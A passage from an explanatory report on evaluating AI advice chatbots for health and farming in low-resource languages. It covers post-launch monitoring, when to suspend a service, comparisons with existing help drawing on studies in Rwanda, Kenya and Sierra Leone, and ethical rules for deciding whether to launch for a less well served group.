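Some of the improvement is hard to measure. The developers added scenarios between rounds, from 15 to 55 in Kenya, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot also carried memories from one simulated user to the next, and once addressed a farmer as a new mother. Two of the authors work for UserTrace, which makes the testing tool. These problems weaken the before-and-after percentages more than the transcripts, which show dangerous advice directly. A round took a few hours, so a team can repeat it often.

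### Monitoring after launch

Checking every answer is too expensive, so monitoring has to rely on a sample. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost for Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 the study paid per assessment.

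A sample costs far less, because its size depends on the number of groups rather than the number of questions. Repeating the $11,000 sample described earlier, with 200 answers from each of six groups, every month would cost about $132,000 a year. A model judge can screen more answers if the team has checked its reliability in each language (see "Grading the answers and judging whether a gap is real").

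If a month's sample of 200 answers contains no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. After a year with none among 2,400, that limit falls to about 0.13%, but only if the system has stayed the same, so the count has to restart with each new model.

**Model updates.** The team should keep a fixed, private set of questions for each group and run it before every update, because an upgrade can improve average performance while making it worse for one group, as Whisper's did for Indian accents. Mittal and colleagues also recommend rechecking every safety fix when the underlying model changes. Some suppliers make this difficult. The name of OpenAI's system in the 51-language study had no version number, so developers could not tell from it that the model had changed. A short weekly test would help reveal such changes.

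People who can't read can't use a complaint form on a website, so they need a way to complain by voice. At the end of a call, the service can invite them to press a key and describe a problem in their own language. Staff can return missed calls so that callers don't have to pay, and health workers or farm agents can pass on complaints they hear. The team should report complaints per 1,000 questions for each group. If a group's figure is very low, the team should check whether the complaint system works for that group.

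**Satisfaction scores** can reward the wrong behaviour, because someone who has just played down a symptom will probably like a reply that agrees. They can also hide specific problems. In the survey of farm-adviser users, satisfaction was well above the usual level for digital farm services, even though many users found the information hard to understand.

The share of users a service serves well can rise without any improvement if badly served users leave. Suppose a service serves 700 of its 1,000 users well and 300 badly. If 200 of the 300 leave, the well-served share rises from 70% to 87.5%. The team should therefore track how many people in each group hang up early, repeat a question, switch to English or never return. It should also call a sample of those who left, since some will have stopped because they got what they needed.

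### When to suspend the service

The team should write its conditions for suspension before launch, when nobody yet has users or revenue to protect. The figures below are invented.

| What monitoring finds | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed answer that could cause serious harm | Stop answering on that topic for the affected group the same day, and review similar answers |
| A group's monthly error rate exceeds its limit | Grade 400 new answers within two weeks, and suspend the service for that group if the rate is still too high |
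| An untested model update | Return to the old version, or suspend the groups that the team has not retested |
| Transferred users wait more than a day | Stop accepting new users until staff clear the queue |

The second row includes a retest because monthly samples are noisy. If 24 of 200 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 12%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the group's true rate may still be below a 10% limit. With six groups checked every month and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, the team can expect three or four false alarms a year. The retest does not apply to dangerous answers, because someone could die if the team waited for a second one.

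Where possible, the team should suspend only the affected language, channel or topic. Ren withdrew an earlier English and Swahili version of the midwives' assistant because nobody had evaluated it in both languages, but kept the English version. Callers to a suspended service should hear a message in their own language that tells them where else to get help. The team should also contact anyone who may have acted on a dangerous answer.

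## Comparing the system with the help people already have

In the worked example at the start, the chatbot is 25 points less accurate for group C than for group A. Whether group C would be better off with the chatbot depends on how often people in group C get a right answer now, which this gap doesn't measure.

| Right answers per 100 questions | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| From the chatbot | 95 | 70 |
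| From existing help | 97 | 38 |
| Gain from the chatbot | −2 | +32 |

Group C gets the worse service but gains a great deal, while group A, whose members can message a good doctor, loses slightly. The two measures can also change independently, since a new clinic in group C's district would reduce that group's gain without changing the gap in service quality between the groups. A team therefore has to measure existing help directly, and few studies have done this well.

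### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Rutunda and colleagues measured both a gap in model performance between languages and the models' advantage over local clinicians. They asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record descriptions of typical patients in Kinyarwanda, and accepted 5,609 of the resulting questions. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five models that are now old wrote answers. Six senior doctors scored a random sample of the answers from 1 to 5, using the 11-criterion rubric described earlier. The final set contained 506 questions, 105 of them graded in Kinyarwanda.

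Every model scored significantly higher than the clinicians. In English, the models' averages ranged from 3.99 for Meditron-70B, an open medical model, to 4.56 for Google's Gemini-2. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average, and at least 0.38 higher on every criterion.

Meditron outscored the clinicians in English, but its output in Kinyarwanda was unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still outscored the clinicians. This drop was small compared with their lead over the clinicians. Each model answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for one from a general practitioner and $3.80 for one from a nurse, though the study probably paid clinicians more than a permanent service would.

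The study's conditions were much more controlled than a real service's. The health workers had a day of training in describing cases fully and were told to record somewhere quiet. Nurses still rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions (21%) as inaudible, incomplete or badly structured. Linguists then corrected the transcripts against the recordings, so speech recognition errors never reached the models. They also corrected the English translations. The first translation program got only 586 of 2,784 questions right, but GPT-4o, which replaced it, needed far fewer corrections.

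Longer answers had an advantage, as with the Kenyan vignettes. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important, and Rutunda and colleagues think the graders preferred the models' fuller, more structured answers. A doctor on the phone can keep an answer short because the health worker can ask a follow-up question, but the study allowed only one question and one answer.

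The clinicians also represented a telephone advice service that does not exist. Rwandan health workers normally follow a national decision chart, on paper or in an app, and decide for themselves whether to refer a patient. If they do worse alone than a general practitioner would, the study understates the gain from using the system, but the tidy questions probably overstate it. Nobody treated a patient using the answers, so the study can't show whether health workers would follow the advice or whether patients would recover sooner.

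A follow-up study has a fairer design because it compares the model with the help patients actually get. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to record 800 real consultations by health workers in two districts. A model would receive each translated transcript without the health worker's decision and make its own referral decision. General practitioners would then judge both decisions without knowing who made them. The model still depends on the questions the health worker asked, so the design can't test how well it would interview a patient itself.

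### The Kenyan clinic trial

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 of Penda's clinical officers to work with an AI tool and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one.

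The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not.

#### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

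The odds ratio divides the odds of failure (failures ÷ non-failures) for officers with AI by the odds for officers without it, so a figure below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. The raw odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08, which slightly favours the officers without AI, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the officers with it.

The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. Because the researchers randomised officers instead of patients, the patients seen with AI and those seen without it came from very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients seen with AI and 401 seen without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how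 this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic whose patients were sicker. Something similar probably happened in the trial, where the tool did better in the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model moves each clinic's estimate towards the average.

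The adjusted result is the better one to use, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. In absolute terms, the tool's effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement. Co-author Bilal Mateen estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

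#### Better notes and unsafe alerts

The officers' notes clearly improved. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in the treatment of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost.

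The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate, together 4.2%. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officers' choice was justified in 28.4% of cases. Since the physicians rated 92% of the alerts safe, most of the unjustified choices were presumably failures to act on good advice.

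These results are weak evidence about a chatbot that patients use directly. A clinical officer examined each patient, recorded the findings in medical terms and could reject a dangerous suggestion. A parent at home has to decide which symptoms to mention and may not recognise bad advice. The 4.2% also covers only red alerts, so it isn't an estimate of how often a chatbot would mislead the public.

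The trial also compared the tool with fairly good care, since Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. The tool might help more in a rural clinic with less support, but the trial didn't test this.

#### The earlier study at the same clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of AI Consult, reported much more positive results. It compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Physicians who graded a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

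Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the study had follow-up answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Both studies therefore found better notes and no clear effect on patients, although their headline results may seem to disagree.

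Coaching seems to have been important. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, which could be due to chance. Managers then began to track how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, told clinicians how they ranked, and arranged weekly coaching. The 13% reduction comes from the period after these changes, so a team that installs the tool without coaching shouldn't expect the same result. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool.

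Clinicians with the tool also learned to avoid some mistakes before it warned them. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. The trial began four days after this study ended. If some officers in the trial's control group had used the tool before, what they learned would have made the two groups more alike.

There are two reasons to treat the earlier study with caution. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on the grader, at 21.5% with GPT-4.1 and 12.7% with physicians.

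### Who gains from AI advice

A system can help people on average and still leave one group worse off. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan business owners to receive a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a set of business guides. They chose the guides because most small businesses in poorer countries can get nothing better. In practice, the control group had almost no help, since only one participant mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

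The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were already doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it. Owners who had been doing well may have gained over 15%, though this estimate is less certain.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so a test that graded only the answers would have missed the difference. Owners received about two dozen suggestions on average and had to choose among them. The weaker owners more often cut prices or bought advertising, which loses money if sales don't rise. The stronger ones chose changes that suited their business, such as using another source of power during blackouts.

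*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Argentina that found the opposite pattern. In the experiment, 1,174 adults worked on a business problem in writing, with or without an AI assistant. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without the assistant, but 0.139 higher with it, because the less educated group improved more.

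The difference between the two tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. The Argentine participants had all the information they needed and produced one document, which the assistant could largely write for them. The Kenyan owners had to decide which advice suited their business, and then faced the consequences. A farmer or a parent who asks a chatbot for advice is usually closer to the second situation. Neither experiment covers people with very little schooling. The less educated Argentines had at least finished high school, and the typical Kenyan owner had a college degree.

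#### Compared with a search engine

For some people, the existing help is a web search. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with the local version of Google on a sample of questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had sent to the chatbot. Other teachers rated either the chatbot's answer or the text of one search result, without knowing which it was. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the search results, even though the chatbot used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

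Search had other drawbacks for these teachers. Only 2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean websites, and loading one page used about 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot answer. But the comparison understated how useful search is, because people normally look at several results and discard the bad ones. The 25 raters came from around the world, so they may have missed errors about Sierra Leone. Many teachers rarely searched anyway. More teachers used books than the internet for teaching information, so a full comparison would have included books.

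Where search works well, a chatbot's advantage may disappear. In trials that the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 2,858 people researched political topics, and their knowledge rose about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. In another experiment, which infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) summarises, people rated advice as less helpful when its writer had used a language model instead of web search.

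### Evidence from farms

Farmers say they use AI advice, but there is little evidence yet about their harvests. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that 70% of surveyed users of its chatbot, FarmerChat, had applied the chatbot's advice within 30 days, and 73% had never used digital advice before. The survey company, 60 Decibels, asked farmers about their recent questions and what they had done in response, which is more reliable than asking whether they found the service useful.

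These figures don't measure how much the chatbot helped, because the farmers might have done the same things without it. People who had never used digital advice may still have relied on a neighbour, a seed dealer or a government adviser. Smaller pilots leave the same question open. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that farm staff in Pakistan used a chatbot almost daily after losing interest in a screen of sensor readings, but the pilot had only five participants and no human adviser for comparison.

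Larger trials should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a randomised trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income. A trial in Ethiopia, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), runs until January 2028. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) is testing in Nigeria whether AI advice on fertiliser works better when it explains how uncertain the returns are.

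Simpler digital services are also an alternative to chatbots. The Devex opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites more than 15 randomised trials of advice by text message, voice or video, and says that such services raise yields overall. Where farmers already receive useful text messages, a trial that compares a chatbot with no advice would overstate the chatbot's benefit.

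### How to measure existing help

A fair comparison puts the same questions to the chatbot and to the people or tools that the group relies on now.

1. **Ask about the last real question.** The team asks members of the group what they last needed to know about health or farming, whom they asked, how long it took, what it cost and what they did next. "Whom would you ask?" tends to produce a more respectable answer than "Whom did you ask?"

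2. **Test each source under normal conditions.** A nurse should answer between patients or by phone, not in a written exam, and be free to ask for details. A relative should answer from memory. Someone from the group should do the web searches on their own phone.

3. **Keep the messy questions.** If the team discards unclear questions, it removes the cases in which a person who can ask for details may have the greatest advantage. The chatbot should receive the original recording or message, not a corrected transcript.

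4. **Grade for what the person needs.** Graders use a checklist for each question, so that a short answer with the right dose isn't marked down for brevity. Someone rewrites all the answers in a similar style, without adding or removing advice, so that graders can't easily recognise the chatbot.

5. **Record "I don't know" separately.** The team also notes whether the source sent the person to someone better, and whether they went.

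6. **Follow what people do.** If possible, the team gives the chatbot to a random half of the group first and compares results after a few weeks or a season. It should report them separately for people with more and less schooling or experience.

The table applies the fifth step to group C, with invented figures for 100 questions.

| Source | Questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" or no answer |
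|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 20 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative or neighbour | 50 | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| Nobody | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All existing help | 100 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| Chatbot | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

If the team counts "I don't know" as wrong, existing help has 62 failures and the chatbot only 30, so the chatbot looks better in every way. If the team leaves those answers out, existing help is right 66% of the time (38 of 58), and the chatbot's 70% looks like a small improvement. Counting them separately shows that the chatbot gives 32 more right answers but also 10 more wrong ones. The group is worse off with the chatbot if a wrong answer does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

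That calculation treats having no answer as neutral, but often it isn't. A parent who asks nobody still decides whether to take the child to the clinic, and may decide wrongly. But a relative who says "I don't know" may prompt the parent to see the nurse, while a confident wrong answer from the chatbot may stop them from going. The team should therefore track each question through to what the person does about it.

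The gain also depends on what help the chatbot replaces. If it is equally accurate on all the questions, it would correctly answer 21 of the 30 that people now ask nobody. For the 20 that now go to the nurse, it would give 14 right answers and six wrong ones, compared with her 16 right and two wrong. The service would do more good if it encouraged people who can reach the nurse to keep asking her.

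## Deciding whether to launch for a group the system serves less well

A team may know how often its system is right for each group and how well people manage without it, but still not know whether to launch, because sensible launch rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same results. This happens in the following hypothetical case of a health advice service.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
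| Share of use | 95% | 5% |
| System: right | 95% | 82% |
| System: firmly wrong | 5% | 18% |
| Existing help: right | 90% | 70% |
| Existing help: wrong | Not measured | 10% |
| Existing help: "don't know" | Not measured | 20% |

The aggregate accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 82% = 94.35%. The next table applies five launch rules to group 2.

| Launch rule | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate bar | At least 90% right overall | Launch |
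| Minimum for every group | At least 85% right in each group | Don't launch |
| Limit on the gap | No more than 5 points between groups | Don't launch, since the gap is 13 points |
| Improvement on existing help | Better for the group than what it has now | Launch if only right answers count; otherwise it depends on the harm from wrong ones |
| Staged release with conditions | Start small and expand only if results hold up | Start with volunteers |

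### An aggregate bar

An aggregate bar gives every question the same weight, whoever asks it. It is easy to check, and a developer can't change the result by dividing users into different groups. The economist John Harsanyi made the classic argument for judging by the average in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-Taking* (1953). He argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. That person would probably be in group 1 and would care mostly about the answers that group gets.

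Good results for a majority can outweigh bad results for a minority. This service would pass, at 90.25%, even if every answer to group 2 were wrong. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses in this way ignores that different people bear them. In an example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a technician is trapped and in severe pain in a television station's transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, small conveniences for 19 users don't make up for a dangerous dose for the twentieth.

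A defender of the single pass mark can reply that the average should count harm rather than answers. If a dangerous answer counted as minus 50, a few would pull the average down. But Harsanyi's chooser would also want to switch the service off for group 2 whenever it did that group more harm than good, because this would raise the average. A single pass mark allows only one decision for the whole service, so it falls short even by the standard of the best argument for it. It is still useful as a quick check that the service works at all.

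### A minimum for every group

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same, a view philosophers call sufficientarianism. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

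A minimum for every group applies a similar idea to answers. Below some level, advice is too unreliable to act on, however well the system serves others. The rule also blocks the worst outcome that an aggregate bar allows and is easy for people outside the team to understand.

But a minimum can withhold help from the people who have least. The system is right 82% of the time for group 2, three points below the 85% minimum, so the group keeps its existing help, which is right only 70% of the time. Nobody proposes withdrawing that help, though it misses the minimum by 15 points. Frankfurt asked whether people have enough, but this rule tests the product instead, and a product that fails the test can still bring people closer to having enough.

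Supporters of a minimum reply that a developer is responsible for the errors it introduces, but not for a neighbour's bad advice. If the system tells a parent to stay at home and the child gets worse, the developer has done harm, not merely failed to help. Supporters also argue that a minimum gives the developer a reason to improve the service, though that reason is weak when the group accounts for 5% of use.

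The argument from responsibility supports a limit on harmful errors more than a minimum accuracy. A team could require, for example, that no more than one answer in a thousand be dangerous. A service that often said "I don't know" could then pass, even if it gave fewer right answers than a service that might fail for giving too many dangerous ones.

Any minimum also requires little of a developer once the service meets it. Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) criticises theories based only on a threshold because they ignore inequality above it. A service that scored 99% for group 1 and 86% for group 2 would meet the minimum, and the rule would give the developer no reason to narrow the 13-point gap.

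### A limit on the gap

The case for limiting the gap in reliability between groups is strongest for public services. If everyone pays for an AI benefits adviser through taxes, it should work about as well for a Hausa speaker as for an English speaker. Gaps also do direct harm where people compete. When a chatbot helps people apply for a fixed number of scholarships, giving one group better advice lowers the other group's chances, even if the other group also gets good advice.

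Derek Parfit named the main objection the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in one way, even when a disaster removes it by making the better-off as badly off as everyone else. A developer can likewise meet a gap limit by giving group 1 a worse model. The table shows how many of every 100 questions are answered correctly for each group, by the system if the group has it and by existing help if it doesn't.

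| Decision | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for nobody | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Launch for group 1 only | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Launch for both | 95 | 82 | 13 |
| Launch for both, with a worse model for group 1 | 87 | 82 | 5 |

Only the last option meets the five-point limit. It results in 760 fewer right answers per 10,000 questions than an ordinary launch for both groups, and it leaves group 1 with worse help than it has now without helping group 2. Launching for group 1 alone removes the gap in the product's scores, because the product then has only one group of users, but it widens the gap in the help people end up with from 20 points to 25. Launching for both groups narrows that gap to 13. A team that wants a gap limit should therefore apply it to the help people end up with, not only to the product's scores.

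In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin defends equality against the levelling-down objection. He accepts that levelling down makes things better in one respect but denies that it makes them better overall, since equality is not the only thing that matters. A launch rule can reflect this view by counting a gap as closed only if no group's results got worse.

Parfit also described egalitarians who object to the way an inequality arose, not to the inequality itself. On their view, group 2 has a complaint if the developer spent almost nothing on its language, but a much weaker one if the missing facts don't exist anywhere. This suggests that when a gap exceeds the five-point limit, the developer should have to explain the cause and pay for a plan to reduce it, but should not have to withhold a useful service. Publicity alone sometimes leads companies to reduce a gap. Barocas and colleagues cite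 follow-up research showing that *Gender Shades* led the companies it tested to address the gaps it had found.

Parfit set out an alternative to equality that avoids levelling down. On his priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. The view gives no reason to make group 1's model worse, but it can change how a team spends its budget. In every 10,000 questions, one extra percentage point of accuracy means 95 more right answers for group 1 or five more for group 2. If all right answers count equally, work on group 2 is worthwhile only when the same money buys at least 19 times as many points there. If a right answer for group 2 counts three times as much, a little over six times as many points is enough.

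### Improvement on existing help

This rule compares how people fare with the system to how they fare without it, which is the difference a launch makes. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues found that models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still outscored local clinicians. A strict limit on the gap between languages could have kept those models from health workers who stood to gain from them.

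Critics answer that the rule sets low standards for poor people. The worse a group's existing help, the easier it is to beat, so a village with no clinic could get a service that no city would accept. Medical researchers had the same argument in the 1990s over trials of cheaper drug courses to stop pregnant women from passing on HIV. A longer course of the drug zidovudine was already known to cut transmission by about two-thirds, but trials in poorer countries gave some women a placebo. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe condemned this in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries* (1997), arguing that researchers should not apply a lower standard because the women were poor. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two US agencies that funded much of the research, replied in *Ethical Complexities of Conducting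 Research in Developing Countries* (1997). They argued that those countries could not afford the longer course, so the question that mattered there was whether a cheaper course was better than the care women could actually get.

A chatbot is easier to justify in one way, because launching it withholds no proven treatment from anyone. But the ministry that decides whether to launch it may be the one that closed the clinic, and that closure shouldn't lower the standard the chatbot has to meet. The team should compare the system with the best help that the same money could buy, as well as with what people have now. Suppose the chatbot's budget could instead pay for a telephone nurse who answered 85 of group 2's 100 questions correctly and three wrongly. The chatbot would give more right answers than existing help, but fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the nurse.

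An approval on these grounds should also expire. A service that was the best available at launch may keep people from getting better help if a better model or a new clinic arrives two years later. The team can set a date for repeating the comparison, and the funder can promise not to cut existing help in the meantime.

### Staged release with conditions

No test before launch shows everything that happens once people act on the system's answers. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluation in a laboratory from evaluation in real use. For example, a laboratory test of a system that controls entry to a building leaves out the guard who decides whether to open the door. A staged release exposes few people at first, and the team can reverse it.

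However, the people in the first stage take risks that protect those who join later. The Belmont Report (1979), written by a US commission after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, warns against choosing research subjects because they are easy to reach or in no position to object. A mother with no clinic nearby may agree to anything that offers advice. If her only health worker starts using the system, she can't refuse it without giving up her care.

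A developer might avoid this by testing only on educated city dwellers, but it would learn very little about group 2. It is better to make refusal easy by letting people keep all the help they had, whether or not they join the trial. The Belmont Report also implies that a group that bears the risks of research should share in its benefits, so the developer should commit in advance to continuing the service for group 2 if the trial succeeds.

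A small trial can still do harm. If 100 volunteers ask five questions each, the system will give firm but wrong answers to about 90 of the 500 questions, so the plan below starts with a nurse checking each answer.

| Stage | Who takes part | Protection | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 volunteers who can also reach a nurse | A nurse checks every answer before the volunteer gets it | The unchecked drafts would have been better than existing help |
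| 2 | 1,000 volunteers | A nurse checks answers on risky topics and a sample of the rest | No confirmed serious harm, and people rarely act on wrong answers |
| 3 | Anyone in the group | Regular monitoring and a line to staff | Yearly comparison with the best available help |

If the nurse catches nine in ten of the bad drafts in the first stage, nine wrong answers reach volunteers instead of 90. The team has to set numbers for these conditions before the trial starts. Those numbers can't come from staging, so the team always has to combine this rule with one of the others.

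### Working through the case

To compare the system with existing help, the team has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Count a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −*k*. For every 100 questions from group 2, the system scores 82 − 18*k* and existing help scores 70 − 10*k*. The system is better if

82 − 18*k* > 70 − 10*k*, or *k* < 1.5

| Harm of a wrong answer (*k*) | System | Existing help | Better for group 2 |
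|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 65 | System |
| 1 | 64 | 60 | System |
| 1.5 | 55 | 55 | Neither |
| 3 | 28 | 40 | Existing help |
| 10 | −98 | −30 | Existing help |

The value of *k* depends mostly on the question. If someone asks which papers to bring to an appointment, a right answer saves one trip and a wrong answer causes an extra one, so *k* is about 1. If they ask about the dose of a child's medicine, *k* could easily be 10 or more. One launch decision for all health questions therefore makes little sense. The team could launch for appointments and paperwork but not for doses, provided it has measured accuracy on each topic separately.

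Group 1 needs the same check, because the 90% alone doesn't show whether existing help answers the other ten questions wrongly or says "don't know". If it says "don't know" to all ten, the system is better for group 1 only when *k* is below 1. If it answers all ten wrongly, the system is better at any *k*.

The calculation also leaves out the value of a "don't know" that sends someone to a better source. If each "don't know" is worth *v* on average, existing help scores 70 − 10*k* + 20*v*, and the condition becomes *k* < 1.5 − 2.5*v*. If a fifth of the people told "don't know" go on to get a right answer and the rest get no answer, *v* is 0.2 and the limit on *k* falls to 1. If *v* is 0.6, existing help is at least as good however harmless the wrong answers are.

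The limit of 1.5 on *k* is uncertain because it depends on the system's measured accuracy. If the 82% comes from 200 graded answers, the margin of error is about five points. At a true accuracy of 77%, the system would be better than existing help only if *k* were below 0.5, while at 87% it would be better up to a *k* of 5.7. Even with 1,000 answers, the limit could be anywhere between about 0.9 and 2.6, and uncertainty about existing help would widen that range. The team should launch only for topics where the system is better than existing help across the plausible range.

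Letting the system withhold answers can sometimes settle whether to launch without agreement on *k*. Suppose it withholds the 20 answers to group 2 that it is least sure of, and half of them would have been wrong.

| Group 2, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing help | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| System, always answering | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| System, withholding its 20 least certain answers | 72 | 8 | 20 |
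| System, withholding 20 answers at random | 65.6 | 14.4 | 20 |

If its confidence scores are useful, the system now gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than existing help, which makes it better at any *k*, but if they are useless it becomes worse on both counts. Models' confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is right in less-resourced languages, so the team has to test the scores in group 2's language before relying on them.

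The launch rule should also state whether accuracy is measured as a share of the answers given or of all questions asked. The abstaining system is right in 90% of the answers it gives, so it passes the 85% minimum and just meets the five-point gap limit. But it answers only 72% of all questions correctly, down from 82%, and fails both requirements on that measure.

The most defensible decision here combines several of the rules. The team should not offer group 2 the unrestricted version. It can offer volunteers in that group an abstaining version that excludes risky topics, as long as tests show that it gives fewer wrong answers than existing help. Because of the 13-point gap, the developer should also commit to a funded plan for improvement. Group 1 doesn't have to wait, unless its launch would take staff or money away from group 2. A team that put more weight on the developer's responsibility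 for errors could reasonably hold back longer, but it would have to accept that the people it was protecting might get worse advice in the meantime.

### When the system is already available

All of this assumes that the team can withhold the system. It can withhold a dedicated service, such as a clinic's telephone line or a farm adviser that a ministry commissions. A general chatbot is different because it already accepts messages in any language. ChatGPT, for example, became available in most of the world's languages without a separate launch decision for each.

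The developer of a general chatbot would have to block group 2's language to withhold the chatbot from that group. Many people in the group would then write in a second language, in which they may express themselves less well, or switch to another chatbot that is no better. Blocking would also end harmless uses such as drafting a letter or practising for an interview.

The developer still has real choices to make for each language:

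- which topics to answer, and which to pass to a local helpline
- how strongly to word the answers
- whether to translate the menus and advertise the product, which people may take as a promise that it works
- whether to let clinics and governments build services on it in that language

A developer can replace its list of "supported" languages with separate lists of languages that passed a test, languages that failed one, and languages nobody has tested. A launch rule for a general chatbot then governs these choices.

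Group 2's existing help may also include general chatbots, so the team should count them when it measures that help and decides whether to launch a dedicated service. If half of the group already asks a general chatbot about medicines, a ministry doesn't protect those people from AI errors by withholding a safer, purpose-built adviser.

### What rules require now

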